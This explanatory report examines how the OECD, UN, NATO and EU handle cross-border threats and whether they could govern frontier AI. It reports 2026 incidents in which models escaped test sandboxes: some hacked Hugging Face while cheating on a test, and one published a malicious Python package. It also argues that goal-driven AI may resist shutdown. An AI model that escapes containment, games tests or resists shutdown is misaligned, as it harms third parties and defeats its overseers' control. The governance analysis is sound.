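# How the EU, NATO, the OECD and the UN handle threats that cross borders, and whether any of them could govern advanced AI

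## Why escaped AI would concern every state, and four ways states cooperate

Governments deal with problems that cross borders through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations (UN), the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the European Union (EU). The OECD compares its members' policies and publishes the results. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, whose Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force. NATO's members promise to defend one another, and the EU's members are bound by shared laws. None of the four was designed with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Governments and researchers now ask whether any of them, or a similar new body, could govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

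The danger is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is faulty, but its owner can switch it off. Loss of control would require a system that is capable enough to get around its overseers, tends to use this ability against their wishes, and has access to the networks or machines it needs. A system that pursues its task without regard for what people want has a reason to resist them even if it is not hostile, because almost any task is easier to finish if the system stays switched on and has more computers.

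Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, or doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to escape control. Others take the possibility of human extinction seriously, which would make loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess names AI as one of four dangers that countries can manage only together, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The book's introduction describes AI as posing "no existential danger today" and puts the hard part of the control problem three to five decades away. Events four years later make that timetable look too slow.

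### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a widely used online library of AI models and data. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models were taking a cybersecurity test and, according to Fortune (2026), trying to cheat on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July.

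Other companies then searched their records, and Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the models reckless and biased in their reasoning because they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real.

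Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, though the model stopped once it identified them as real companies (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own testing, in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

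None of this amounts to loss of control. The developers could still shut the models down, and they had run the tests with weaker safeguards than their public products carry. Anthropic also found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the assigned exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. OpenAI nonetheless calls its incident a "warning shot". The order of events at Hugging Face probably matters most for other governments. The victim raised the alarm four days before the developer knew its own models were responsible.

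### Why one state cannot deal with it alone

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model in any country. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others guard them, but a thief could steal them or, in the worst case, the model could copy its own weights to machines elsewhere. Models already cross borders routinely. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's American models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to help it respond.

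Harm crosses borders just as easily. Programmers everywhere use the same library of Python packages, so a malicious package placed there by a model in one country can reach computers in any other. A government that closed every dangerous laboratory in its own country would still be exposed to those elsewhere. OpenAI also expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

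Bess expected advanced AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because bombs need rare materials and big plants and leave a radioactive trace, whereas AI would come out of many laboratories and be easy to hide. Bess seems to have been right that a finished model is easy to copy. But building a new one at the frontier still takes data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, and most serious proposals for an international agreement rely on this.

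### Three kinds of shared problem

How much cooperation a problem needs depends on its structure. The economist Scott Barrett analyzed this for public goods in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* A public good is something people can use without using it up and can't easily stop others from using. Whiteside's review of the book (2009) gives the usual example of a lighthouse, which warns every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing. Everyone is tempted to let someone else pay, so too few lighthouses get built.

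According to Anomaly's review of *Why Cooperate?* (2009), Barrett's goods differ in how many countries have to contribute. One capable country could deflect an asteroid and save everybody. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails. Protecting the ozone layer takes most countries, though a small one like Monaco could stay out without doing much damage. Barrett also gives a chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do. This works only if every capable party holds back from something it is tempted to do. These categories predate frontier AI, but different parts of the AI problem fit different categories.

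Safety research is like the asteroid case. If one laboratory found a dependable way to make models follow human intentions and published it, every country could use it. Anomaly notes that even goods like this tend to be underfunded, since leaders would rather see another country pay. AI also differs from the asteroid case in that the country that makes the discovery cannot make anyone else apply it.

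Containment is closer to polio, because keeping dangerous models inside their test environments and their weights away from thieves works only as well as the most careless holder's precautions. An outside firm, Irregular, was running the test in which Gemini broke out, and a spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the same security faults had led to incidents at other AI companies. One contractor's lapse exposed several of the world's most advanced developers. Even when everyone is fairly careful, the combined risk is high. If ten countries each have a 95% chance of keeping their models contained, independently of one another, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

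The race to build more capable models is a problem of mutual restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how safeguards built into AI chips could support treaties, describes how each side is tempted to break an agreement first because doing so improves its chance of winning the race, even though both sides then lose the reduction in risk that the agreement provided.

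The strength of the temptation is disputed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) groups AI with climate change and space debris as a failure of coordination, but allows that AI may be a problem of assurance, in which each party would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the others would too. In a made-up example, two states get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If a state that races alone gets 4, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. If racing alone is so dangerous that the state gets only 2, each does best by holding back as long as the other does.

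The structure of the problem depends partly on what governments believe. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely will expect the payoff of 4, and one that takes the risk seriously will expect the 2. Shared scientific assessment therefore matters more than it might seem to, because it could turn a contest into a problem of trust. States would still need to trust each other, since in both versions a state that expects its rival to race will race too.

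Treaties can also change states' incentives. Barrett's best example is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, which made staying out expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set limits for only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without limiting their own emissions. Anomaly finds this account incomplete, because the ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect, since a state that gives up a more capable model has no cheap substitute for it.

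### When cheating pays

A rule of thumb, here called the compliance condition, ties these considerations together. A party keeps its word when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Under a hypothetical treaty limiting the size of AI training runs, a state could gain 10 by secretly breaking the limit and would face a penalty of 15 if inspectors found out. If inspectors detect half of all violations, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the state still gains by cheating. If they detect 80%, the expected penalty is 12, which is more than the gain. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the detection rate exceeds two thirds. The treaty's members could instead keep the detection rate at 50% and raise the penalty above 20. That would avoid the expense of more inspections, but members would have to actually impose the harsher penalty.

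Detection depends on verification, which means using inspections or technical means to check whether a party is doing what it promised. Adding checks does not always help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a sensible cheat picks the route least likely to be discovered, so a system's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest check. If inspectors would notice 90% of undeclared data centres but only 50% of forbidden work inside declared ones, the overall chance of detection is about 50%. This simplified estimate leaves out cheats who spread small violations over several routes.

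The compliance condition also assumes that punishment comes in time to matter. It usually does for a breach of fishing quotas or trade rules, because the damage is limited, the offender can still be punished, and the other members can carry on. But if a breach leads to an AI beyond human control, or gives one state a lead nobody can challenge, there may be no one left who can impose the penalty. In the earlier example of a treaty with 80% detection, if only half of the discoveries come early enough for the other members to act, the expected penalty falls from 12 to 0.8 × 0.5 × 15 = 6. Cheating then becomes worthwhile again, even though inspectors detect the same share of breaches as before.

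*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem. Two rival countries pause AI development, and if one secretly resumes, the other resumes too. That threat works only while there is time to carry it out. The stock of compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models, keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In the paper's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach a paused leader at the start, but only 5.74 months two years later. Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, so they are not a forecast. But the mechanism seems sound, and it implies that an agreement that deters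 cheating this year may fail to deter it two years later, even if neither its text nor anyone's intentions change.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if verification ran in nearly real time, a state that cheated would have to complete a decisive move within perhaps hours to escape a response. This is a reason for optimism that states could respond in time to one another's deliberate cheating.

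Penalties do less to prevent accidents. Nobody at Google or Irregular chose to have Gemini enter three companies' systems, so there was no decision for a penalty to influence. Penalties can make firms more careful beforehand, but they can't affect a system that has already escaped. Enforcement for AI therefore has to rely more on making it impossible to break a commitment than on penalizing those who do. It would have to stop a dangerous training run before it starts, for example by controlling access to the chips.

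### Bess's four levels of integration

Stopping a training run in advance means letting outsiders into decisions that governments regard as their own. Bess (2022) argues in *The International Dimension* that climate treaties, arms control and the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic weapons all fell short chiefly because every nation still fends for itself and resists such outside involvement.

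Bess proposes extending the international institutions that states have already built. The chapter *A Promising Track Record* (2022) follows their growth since 1900, spurred by world wars, economic crises and environmental disasters, and presents the OECD, the UN, NATO and the EU as distinct levels of rising integration. This ranking supports the argument that stronger global institutions would continue an existing trend towards shared decisions. The argument relies heavily on the EU. *Planet in Peril* lists five obstacles to repeating the EU's path worldwide, but treats that path as proof that states can give up sovereignty step by step.

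The four are ordered roughly by how much freedom their members give up. OECD governments undergo peer review, in which other members examine their conduct and usually publish a report, but they can ignore the advice. UN members accept that the Security Council can give them orders. NATO allies rely on each other for their survival and plan their defence together. EU members are subject to supranational law, which is made above the level of the state and binds a country and its courts even if its government voted against it.

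In the table, a consensus rule means that a decision passes only if no member objects. The veto lets any one of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) block a substantive decision.

| | OECD | UN | NATO | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1961 | 1945 | 1949 | 1993, out of communities dating from 1952 |
| Members at the start of 2026 | 38 | 193 | 32 | 27 |
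| United States a member? | Yes | Yes, with a veto | Yes | No |
| China a member? | No | Yes, with a veto | No | No |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Security Council: 9 of 15 votes and no veto. General Assembly: a majority, or two thirds on important questions | Consensus | Mostly 55% of states with 65% of the population; unanimity on tax and most foreign policy |
| Legal force | Some binding decisions, but mostly soft law (agreed principles with no legal penalty for breach) | Security Council decisions bind all members; most General Assembly resolutions do not | A binding treaty, but each ally chooses how to respond to an attack | Supranational law |
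| Means of enforcement | Peer review and public comparison | Sanctions or force, if the Security Council agrees | Political pressure on members; military deterrence of outsiders | Court rulings, fines and withheld funds |

Based on formal powers alone, the middle of Bess's ranking could be reversed, because the Security Council can issue orders to 193 states and NATO cannot issue orders to any. The case for placing NATO higher is that its members train and plan together every day, while vetoes often leave the Council unable to act. Bess calls today's UN "a mess" and would like to abolish the veto.

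The EU has the most power over its members, but neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is one of them. The UN is the only one of the four to which both belong, and each can block any attempt at coercion there. A deal of the sort Gan describes would need only these two countries, and small numbers make cooperation between rivals easier, but it would leave some 190 other countries living with a risk they had no part in managing.

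The other difficulty with using the ranking as a guide is that integration takes a long time. Western Europe took about four decades to go from the aftermath of the Second World War to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the EU, and Bess picks 2150 as the date for a mature system of global government. In the scenario that Gan uses, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. That may well be too fast, but even if it took ten times as long, gradual integration on the European pattern would come too late. Governments would have to work with institutions that already exist or that they can set up quickly.

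Whichever body states chose would also need legitimacy, the belief among those affected that it has the right to decide. Legitimacy can come from procedure, when people accept a decision because they or their representatives had a say and the body followed its own rules. It can also come from results, when people accept a body because it solves their problem, much as passengers accept air safety rules they never voted on. The UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, is strong on procedure. The OECD leaves out most of the world's countries, and outsiders who adopt its standards do so largely because the standards work.

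A body that guards against loss of control would find it hard to win acceptance through results. If it succeeded, nothing would happen, and critics could say that nothing was going to happen anyway. Meanwhile, it would visibly delay products and put inspectors in data centres. Near misses like those of 2026 might persuade some people that the danger is real. To win acceptance from others, the body would have to rely on its procedures, so countries with no frontier AI of their own would also want a say in it.

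## The OECD: peer review and voluntary reporting by AI companies

Of the four bodies in Bess's ranking, the OECD restricts its members the least. It has no court and can't fine a government. It consists mainly of a staff of economists and policy specialists in Paris and many committees and working groups, where officials who do the same job in different countries meet regularly.

An OECD committee usually starts by agreeing on what to measure. Governments then supply figures in a common format, the staff publish a comparison, and the committee may draft a recommendation describing good practice. Recommendations pass by consensus and have no legal force, though members expect one another to try to follow them. Members can also adopt binding decisions or negotiate treaties, but they do this far less often.

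Publishing a comparison of countries is sometimes enough to change policy. In 2001 the OECD published its first international results on the school performance of 15-year-olds, and Germany scored below average. Many Germans had thought their schools were among the best in the world. Within a few years Germany had adopted national education standards and opened many more all-day schools, although the OECD had not ordered it to. It helped that voters cared about the result, and that pupils in every country took the same test, so no ministry could set its own score.

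### Peer review and foreign bribery

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires more of governments, because they have to prosecute their own exporters. Its 46 parties include every OECD member and eight other countries, among them Brazil and South Africa. Each must make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. This is a problem of mutual restraint, because a country that ignores its companies' bribes can help them win contracts while other countries enforce the ban.

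The parties review one another in phases. In Phase 1, they checked whether each country's law met the treaty's terms. In Phase 2, from 2001, they examined whether police and prosecutors were equipped to apply that law. Phase 3, from 2010, covered enforcement, and Phase 4, from 2016, focuses on each country's weak points.

Officials from two other countries lead each examination. From Phase 2 onwards, they have visited the country under review to question prosecutors, companies, lawyers and journalists, then drafted a report with recommendations. Its government can comment on the report but can't block it, an exception to the usual consensus rule. The OECD then publishes the report. If the government ignores the recommendations, the other parties can repeat the review, write to its ministers, send a delegation or issue a public warning.

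This pressure helped change the law in Britain. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems and its sales to Saudi Arabia. The other parties objected, sent examiners back to London and criticised Britain's outdated bribery law in a 2008 report. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. The OECD reviews were not the only cause, since domestic campaigners also wanted the change, but they gave those campaigners an official verdict to quote.

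Prosecutions, however, have been uneven. By the OECD's count, 128 foreign bribery schemes ended in penalties in the United States between 1999 and mid-2014, compared with 26 in Germany, 11 in South Korea, six each in Britain, Italy and Switzerland, and three in Japan. Twenty-four of the 41 countries then in the convention had none. When examiners returned to Japan in 2019, they found that it had prosecuted five cases in 20 years. The campaign group Transparency International graded 47 exporting countries in 2022 and found only two, the United States and Switzerland, actively enforcing their laws, down from seven in 2018.

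Peer review therefore helped get laws passed almost everywhere, but a handful of prosecutors obtained nearly all the penalties. American prosecutors mattered most because they could also prosecute foreign companies that sold shares in the United States. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on new investigations under the American foreign bribery law, arguing that its enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. New guidelines in June 2025 let cases resume, but with a narrower focus on matters such as drug cartels, national security and harm to American competitors. The other parties can criticise this in a review but cannot reverse it.

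This is an awkward precedent for AI. Frontier developers, like big exporters, are national champions, so governments have the same reasons to go easy on them. A system that depends on one powerful country's willingness to punish violators also loses most of its effect when that country is no longer willing.

### From principles to a code for AI companies

OECD members adopted their AI Principles in May 2019, the first standard on AI agreed between governments. The document sets out five principles, covering broad social benefit, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and makes five recommendations to governments. A month later, the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

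The May 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles came closer to addressing loss of control. It called for mechanisms, where appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Governments accepted this idea without agreeing on how to test whether such mechanisms work.

The Hiroshima AI Process addresses companies directly. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched it at its 2023 summit in Japan and adopted a voluntary code of conduct that year. The code sets out 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks before release and reporting publicly on what their systems can do. The risks it lists for developers to consider include models that copy themselves or train other models.

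The G7 asked the OECD to monitor whether companies apply the code, and the OECD opened a reporting system in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the system's first year. Companies answered 39 questions under seven headings, including how they find and evaluate risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. They were supposed to explain their methods instead of answering yes or no.

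### Who reports, and what they report

Organisations submitted 25 reports in the first round, in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a chamber of commerce's copy of an OECD announcement. Bogen and colleagues broke down the 24 reports submitted by late November. Japanese organisations filed nine and American ones seven. Two came from Canada, two from Germany, and one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

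Chinese developers cannot take part. An organisation has to come from an OECD country, a member of the related Global Partnership on AI, or a country that has signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China is none of these. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies as committed at the launch. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, both eligible American companies, are not among them.

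The OECD released a simpler second version in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations promised to use it. The OECD's list (2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI are again missing, as are Anthropic and Google, though a company can report without pledging to. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, counted 31 reports between June and September.

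The first reports were hard to compare, partly because they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Bogen and colleagues also describe a University of Tokyo study in which researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports and faced objections. Those objections matter because the pressure on Germany over its schools came from a published ranking. The second version adds tick-box answers to several questions, so readers can at least count how many organisations report a given practice.

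The new answers provide indirect evidence about loss of control, and most of it concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks that agents bring, and 16 describe how they include agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessing the whole setup, including the tools an agent can use and the other systems it can connect to.

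The last figure is the most worrying. The Anthropic incidents began with a faulty set-up around the model, which a company will miss if it examines only the model. Some of the other 18 organisations may well check the set-up without mentioning it, and many of them only run customer-service bots or similar products. Even so, fewer than a third of the organisations with agents addressed the question that the break-ins raised.

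A report can also be complete and still not reveal much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all filed reports in 2025, and all three had models break into outside systems in 2026. The reports described each company's general approach to managing risk. A faulty network setting in one test would hardly show up in a report that general.

### What happens to a company that reports badly

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that a reporting organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

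The only penalty is removal from the OECD's public list. The OECD can remove an organisation that goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with what it reported. Since OECD staff don't verify the substance of reports, someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would usually have to expose a false answer first.

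Both the chance of detection and the penalty in the compliance condition are small. The penalty also falls only on companies that take part, because a company that has never reported has no listing to lose. A company that reports honestly can lose its listing if it then misses a deadline.

The Anti-Bribery Convention is weakly enforced, but it is still much stricter than the OECD's AI reporting system. Its examiners come from other countries, they can question people outside the government under review, and that government can't stop publication. In the AI reporting system, companies describe themselves and nobody examines them, so it lacks peer review, the OECD's best tool.

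Governments could add peer review. Two countries could examine how a third oversees its AI developers, visit its safety institute and regulators, question company staff and publish what they found. The United States would have to agree to be examined, but it has done so for bribery since the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention began.

### Monitoring incidents from the news

The OECD also has a source of information that doesn't depend on companies filling in forms. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news reports of AI causing harm, or nearly causing it, and groups articles about the same event. The OECD has also published common definitions of both terms. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

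The monitor was up to date enough in late 2026 to cover the break-ins. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites the monitor's October entry on agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping their test environments. But a monitor built on news can record only what has become public. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, and anyone relying on news reports could not learn of them until Google confirmed them, after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

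A stronger system would get its reports from the developers. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices in designing such a system, including who must report and to whom, whether near misses count, whether people who report can stay anonymous, and how to enforce the duty to report. The OECD's monitor relies on journalists for its reports and does not require anyone to report.

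Experience in other fields suggests that voluntary reporting isn't enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Transport has investigative boards that look for the root causes of accidents, and the American government has moved towards compulsory reporting for some kinds of cyberattack. A company has good reason not to disclose that its AI model escaped from a test, at least until it learns that its competitors' models have done the same.

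### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest attempt at voluntary cooperation came from outside the OECD, though it builds on the Hiroshima process. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, most of them joining by video, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three main commitments:

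- Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which explicitly include loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- Everyone involved accepts responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build ways to shut down models under their control.
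- The signers will share information about serious incidents and develop rapid alerts. Governments will also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Six states signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the next day, the Dutch government's list included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It had nine companies, as the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed.

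The absentees are more important than the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta, which have both had models break into real companies' systems, did not sign either.

Hugging Face and OpenAI have now both signed the Call's promise to share timely information about "AI control incidents". Such a promise would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face knew of the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Call's shutdown commitment also covers training and internal use, which is where the 2026 break-ins happened. Rules that apply only once a product goes on sale would not have covered them.

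But the shutdown commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not cover a model that had copied itself to someone else's machines. The signers also promise strict compliance with whatever standards their national authorities establish or recognise, which means little in a country that has no such standards. If an incident occurs, they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

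CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Before the meeting, CeSIA had predicted in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that companies would abandon, get around or ignore voluntary principles. It called for an international agency that could set red lines and check whether developers respect them.

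Fewer companies would probably have signed a call with hard limits, as Macron's defenders could argue. That defence is weaker for the governments that matter most, since neither the United States nor China signed even the soft version.

### How far voluntary cooperation can go

The best argument for the OECD's approach is that it can start without waiting for everyone. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that many overlapping groups will adapt faster to AI than one central authority. If one group stalls, others carry on, and governments can see which approaches work. They compare this with the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on standards maintained by a loose set of organisations.

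The comparison works better for research and standards than for containment. When several groups develop tests for dangerous behaviour, one good test can serve them all. Containment depends on the least careful developer, so forming more groups of willing companies does not address the risk from a company that joins none of them. Kerry and colleagues also acknowledge that the internet's design left security weaknesses that engineers had to fix afterwards. There may be no chance to make such fixes once a model has escaped control.

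The OECD's approach is not always quick. The Hiroshima process began in May 2023, and the reporting system opened 21 months later. That is fast for diplomacy, but longer than the 18 months in Gan's scenario of rapid AI progress. Revisions go faster once a system exists. No parliament has to ratify changes to the questionnaire, and the OECD added questions about agents within 16 months of the launch.

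Making it easy to join helps to bring in small companies. Bogen and colleagues suggest that reporting can also benefit participants, by pushing organisations with immature processes to improve them and prompting larger ones to coordinate internally. The drawback is that when promises demand little, companies can choose the ones they like. Google stayed out of the Paris Call but signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten general commitments that developers agreed after an invitation from King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, December 2026).

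Common definitions may be the most lasting result of the OECD's work on AI. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* examines where its reporting questions overlap with EU instruments, including a code of practice for general-purpose models. If a government later makes incident reports compulsory, it can start from terms that dozens of countries already use. Agreeing on definitions is slow, but a binding agreement would need them anyway, because inspectors can't enforce a limit that each country measures differently.

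China's absence is a harder objection to answer. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded countries and only narrow common ground in wider groups, so leaving China out may make it easier for the rest to agree. This works for sharing test methods. But in a race, if American companies expect Chinese companies to carry on, they will not hold back because Japan and Canada take part in voluntary reporting. The G20's endorsement in 2019 shows that China can accept OECD ideas as general principles that require no sacrifice from it.

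Poorer countries object for a different reason, which is that a club of mostly rich states writes the rules for a danger everyone shares. The G7 has tried to include more countries through a Hiroshima "Friends Group" of 57 countries and one region. But countries that support the code did not necessarily help write it, and a body that may one day have to delay a popular technology will need people to accept how it reached its decisions.

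There is no penalty because members haven't agreed to one, though the OECD's methods would allow it. Its staff and committees also worked out the global minimum tax, which lets other countries collect the difference when one country undertaxes a multinational company.

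## The OECD's global minimum tax: penalties built into an agreement

Governments have long competed for multinational companies by cutting taxes on profits. The average corporate tax rate among OECD members fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 23% two decades later. Some companies responded by moving factories and staff. Others moved only their profits, for example by giving a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having the rest of the group pay to use it. Tax competition is a problem of mutual restraint, because a government that keeps its rate high loses revenue to governments that cut theirs.

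In October 2021, 137 countries and territories, including China and India, agreed on a minimum tax of 15%. They negotiated it in the Inclusive Framework, a tax forum that the OECD and the G20 opened to non-members. Janet Yellen, then the American treasury secretary, said that almost the entire world economy had decided to "end the race to the bottom" (quoted in Devereux, Simmler and colleagues, *What Is the Substance-Based Carve-Out under Pillar 2?*).

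In December 2021 the OECD published model rules for a global minimum tax, in *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy*, for governments to copy into their own tax laws. The OECD can't collect taxes or punish a country that undercuts the others, and no government has to adopt the rules. But governments that adopt them can collect the tax that other governments leave uncollected.

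### Who pays and who collects

The tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. A group works out its tax rate separately for each country, by dividing the tax it pays there by the profit it makes there. Wherever the rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax. The rules give countries a claim to this money in a fixed order:

| Who may collect | When | Official name |
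|---|---|---|
| The host country, where the group made the profit | Before anyone else, if it has a domestic top-up tax | Qualified domestic minimum top-up tax |
| The country of the parent company | If the host country leaves tax uncollected | Income inclusion rule |
| Other countries where the group operates | If tax is still missing after that | Undertaxed profits rule, or backstop |

Suppose a German company makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there, and because the minimum is 15%, Germany collects another €10 million. If Germany had no such rule, other countries where the company operates could divide the €10 million among themselves. The company pays €15 million in every case, so it saves nothing by booking its profit in the low-tax country. That country also gains nothing by undercutting others, and it could collect the €10 million itself by introducing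 a domestic top-up tax.

This example leaves out several exemptions. The most important is for real local activity, and it exempts profit equal to a percentage of the company's local payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment there. The percentages started at 10% for payroll and 8% for buildings and equipment, and will fall to 5% for both over ten years. If the German company had €60 million of payroll and equipment in the low-tax country, the final rate would exempt €3 million of profit and reduce the top-up from €10 million to €9.7 million. Other exemptions cover very small operations and international shipping, and since 2026 the rules have treated some tax incentives more generously.

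Low-tax countries can therefore still compete for factories and staff. The law professor Adam Kern argued in 2025 that the minimum tax reduces competition for profits but increases competition for investment, and that the cost of that increase could be substantial.

### Why tax havens joined

The economist Michael Devereux predicted in 2022 that the agreement would spread largely through self-interest. Large countries with many corporate headquarters had reason to adopt it, and once they did, host countries would have reason to follow. A host country could no longer save companies money by not collecting the top-up tax, so it might as well collect the tax itself. Pascal Saint-Amans, the OECD's outgoing tax chief, spoke admiringly of the design's "devilish logic", according to the specialist publication Tax Notes.

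In *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, Cui (2024) argued that adoption was not inevitable and called the backstop's enforcement power "illusory". To use the backstop, a country has to collect tax from a local subsidiary on profits that another part of the group made abroad. The company and its home government are both likely to object.

Many governments have adopted the tax. The EU agreed a directive in December 2022 and Britain passed its law in 2023. According to KPMG's *OECD clarifies GIR central filing* (2026), the tax was in force for 2024 in 37 members of the Inclusive Framework and in Cyprus, which is not a member. That is about a quarter of the countries and territories that had agreed to it, but more have followed. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Announces Pillar 2 Global Minimum Tax Common Understanding, Central Record Updates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OECD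 updated its record of national laws for the Bahamas, Kenya and Kuwait, among others. Kenya had refused to join the agreement in 2021.

The best evidence for Devereux's prediction comes from places that built their economies on low taxes. Ireland attracted companies for two decades with a tax rate of 12.5%. It now expects €5 billion from the top-up next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey also expect windfalls, according to Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026).

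Peer review also has more force here than it does for bribery. Members of the Inclusive Framework review one another's laws to decide whether they qualify under the common rules. The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* includes the method they agreed for full reviews in September 2026. If a country's domestic top-up tax fails the review, the country loses its priority over other countries' claims and can lose tax revenue.

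### The exemption for American companies

The Biden administration helped negotiate the agreement, but Congress never put it into law. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump withdrew American support. His administration then demanded that other countries exempt American companies from the parent-country rule and the backstop.

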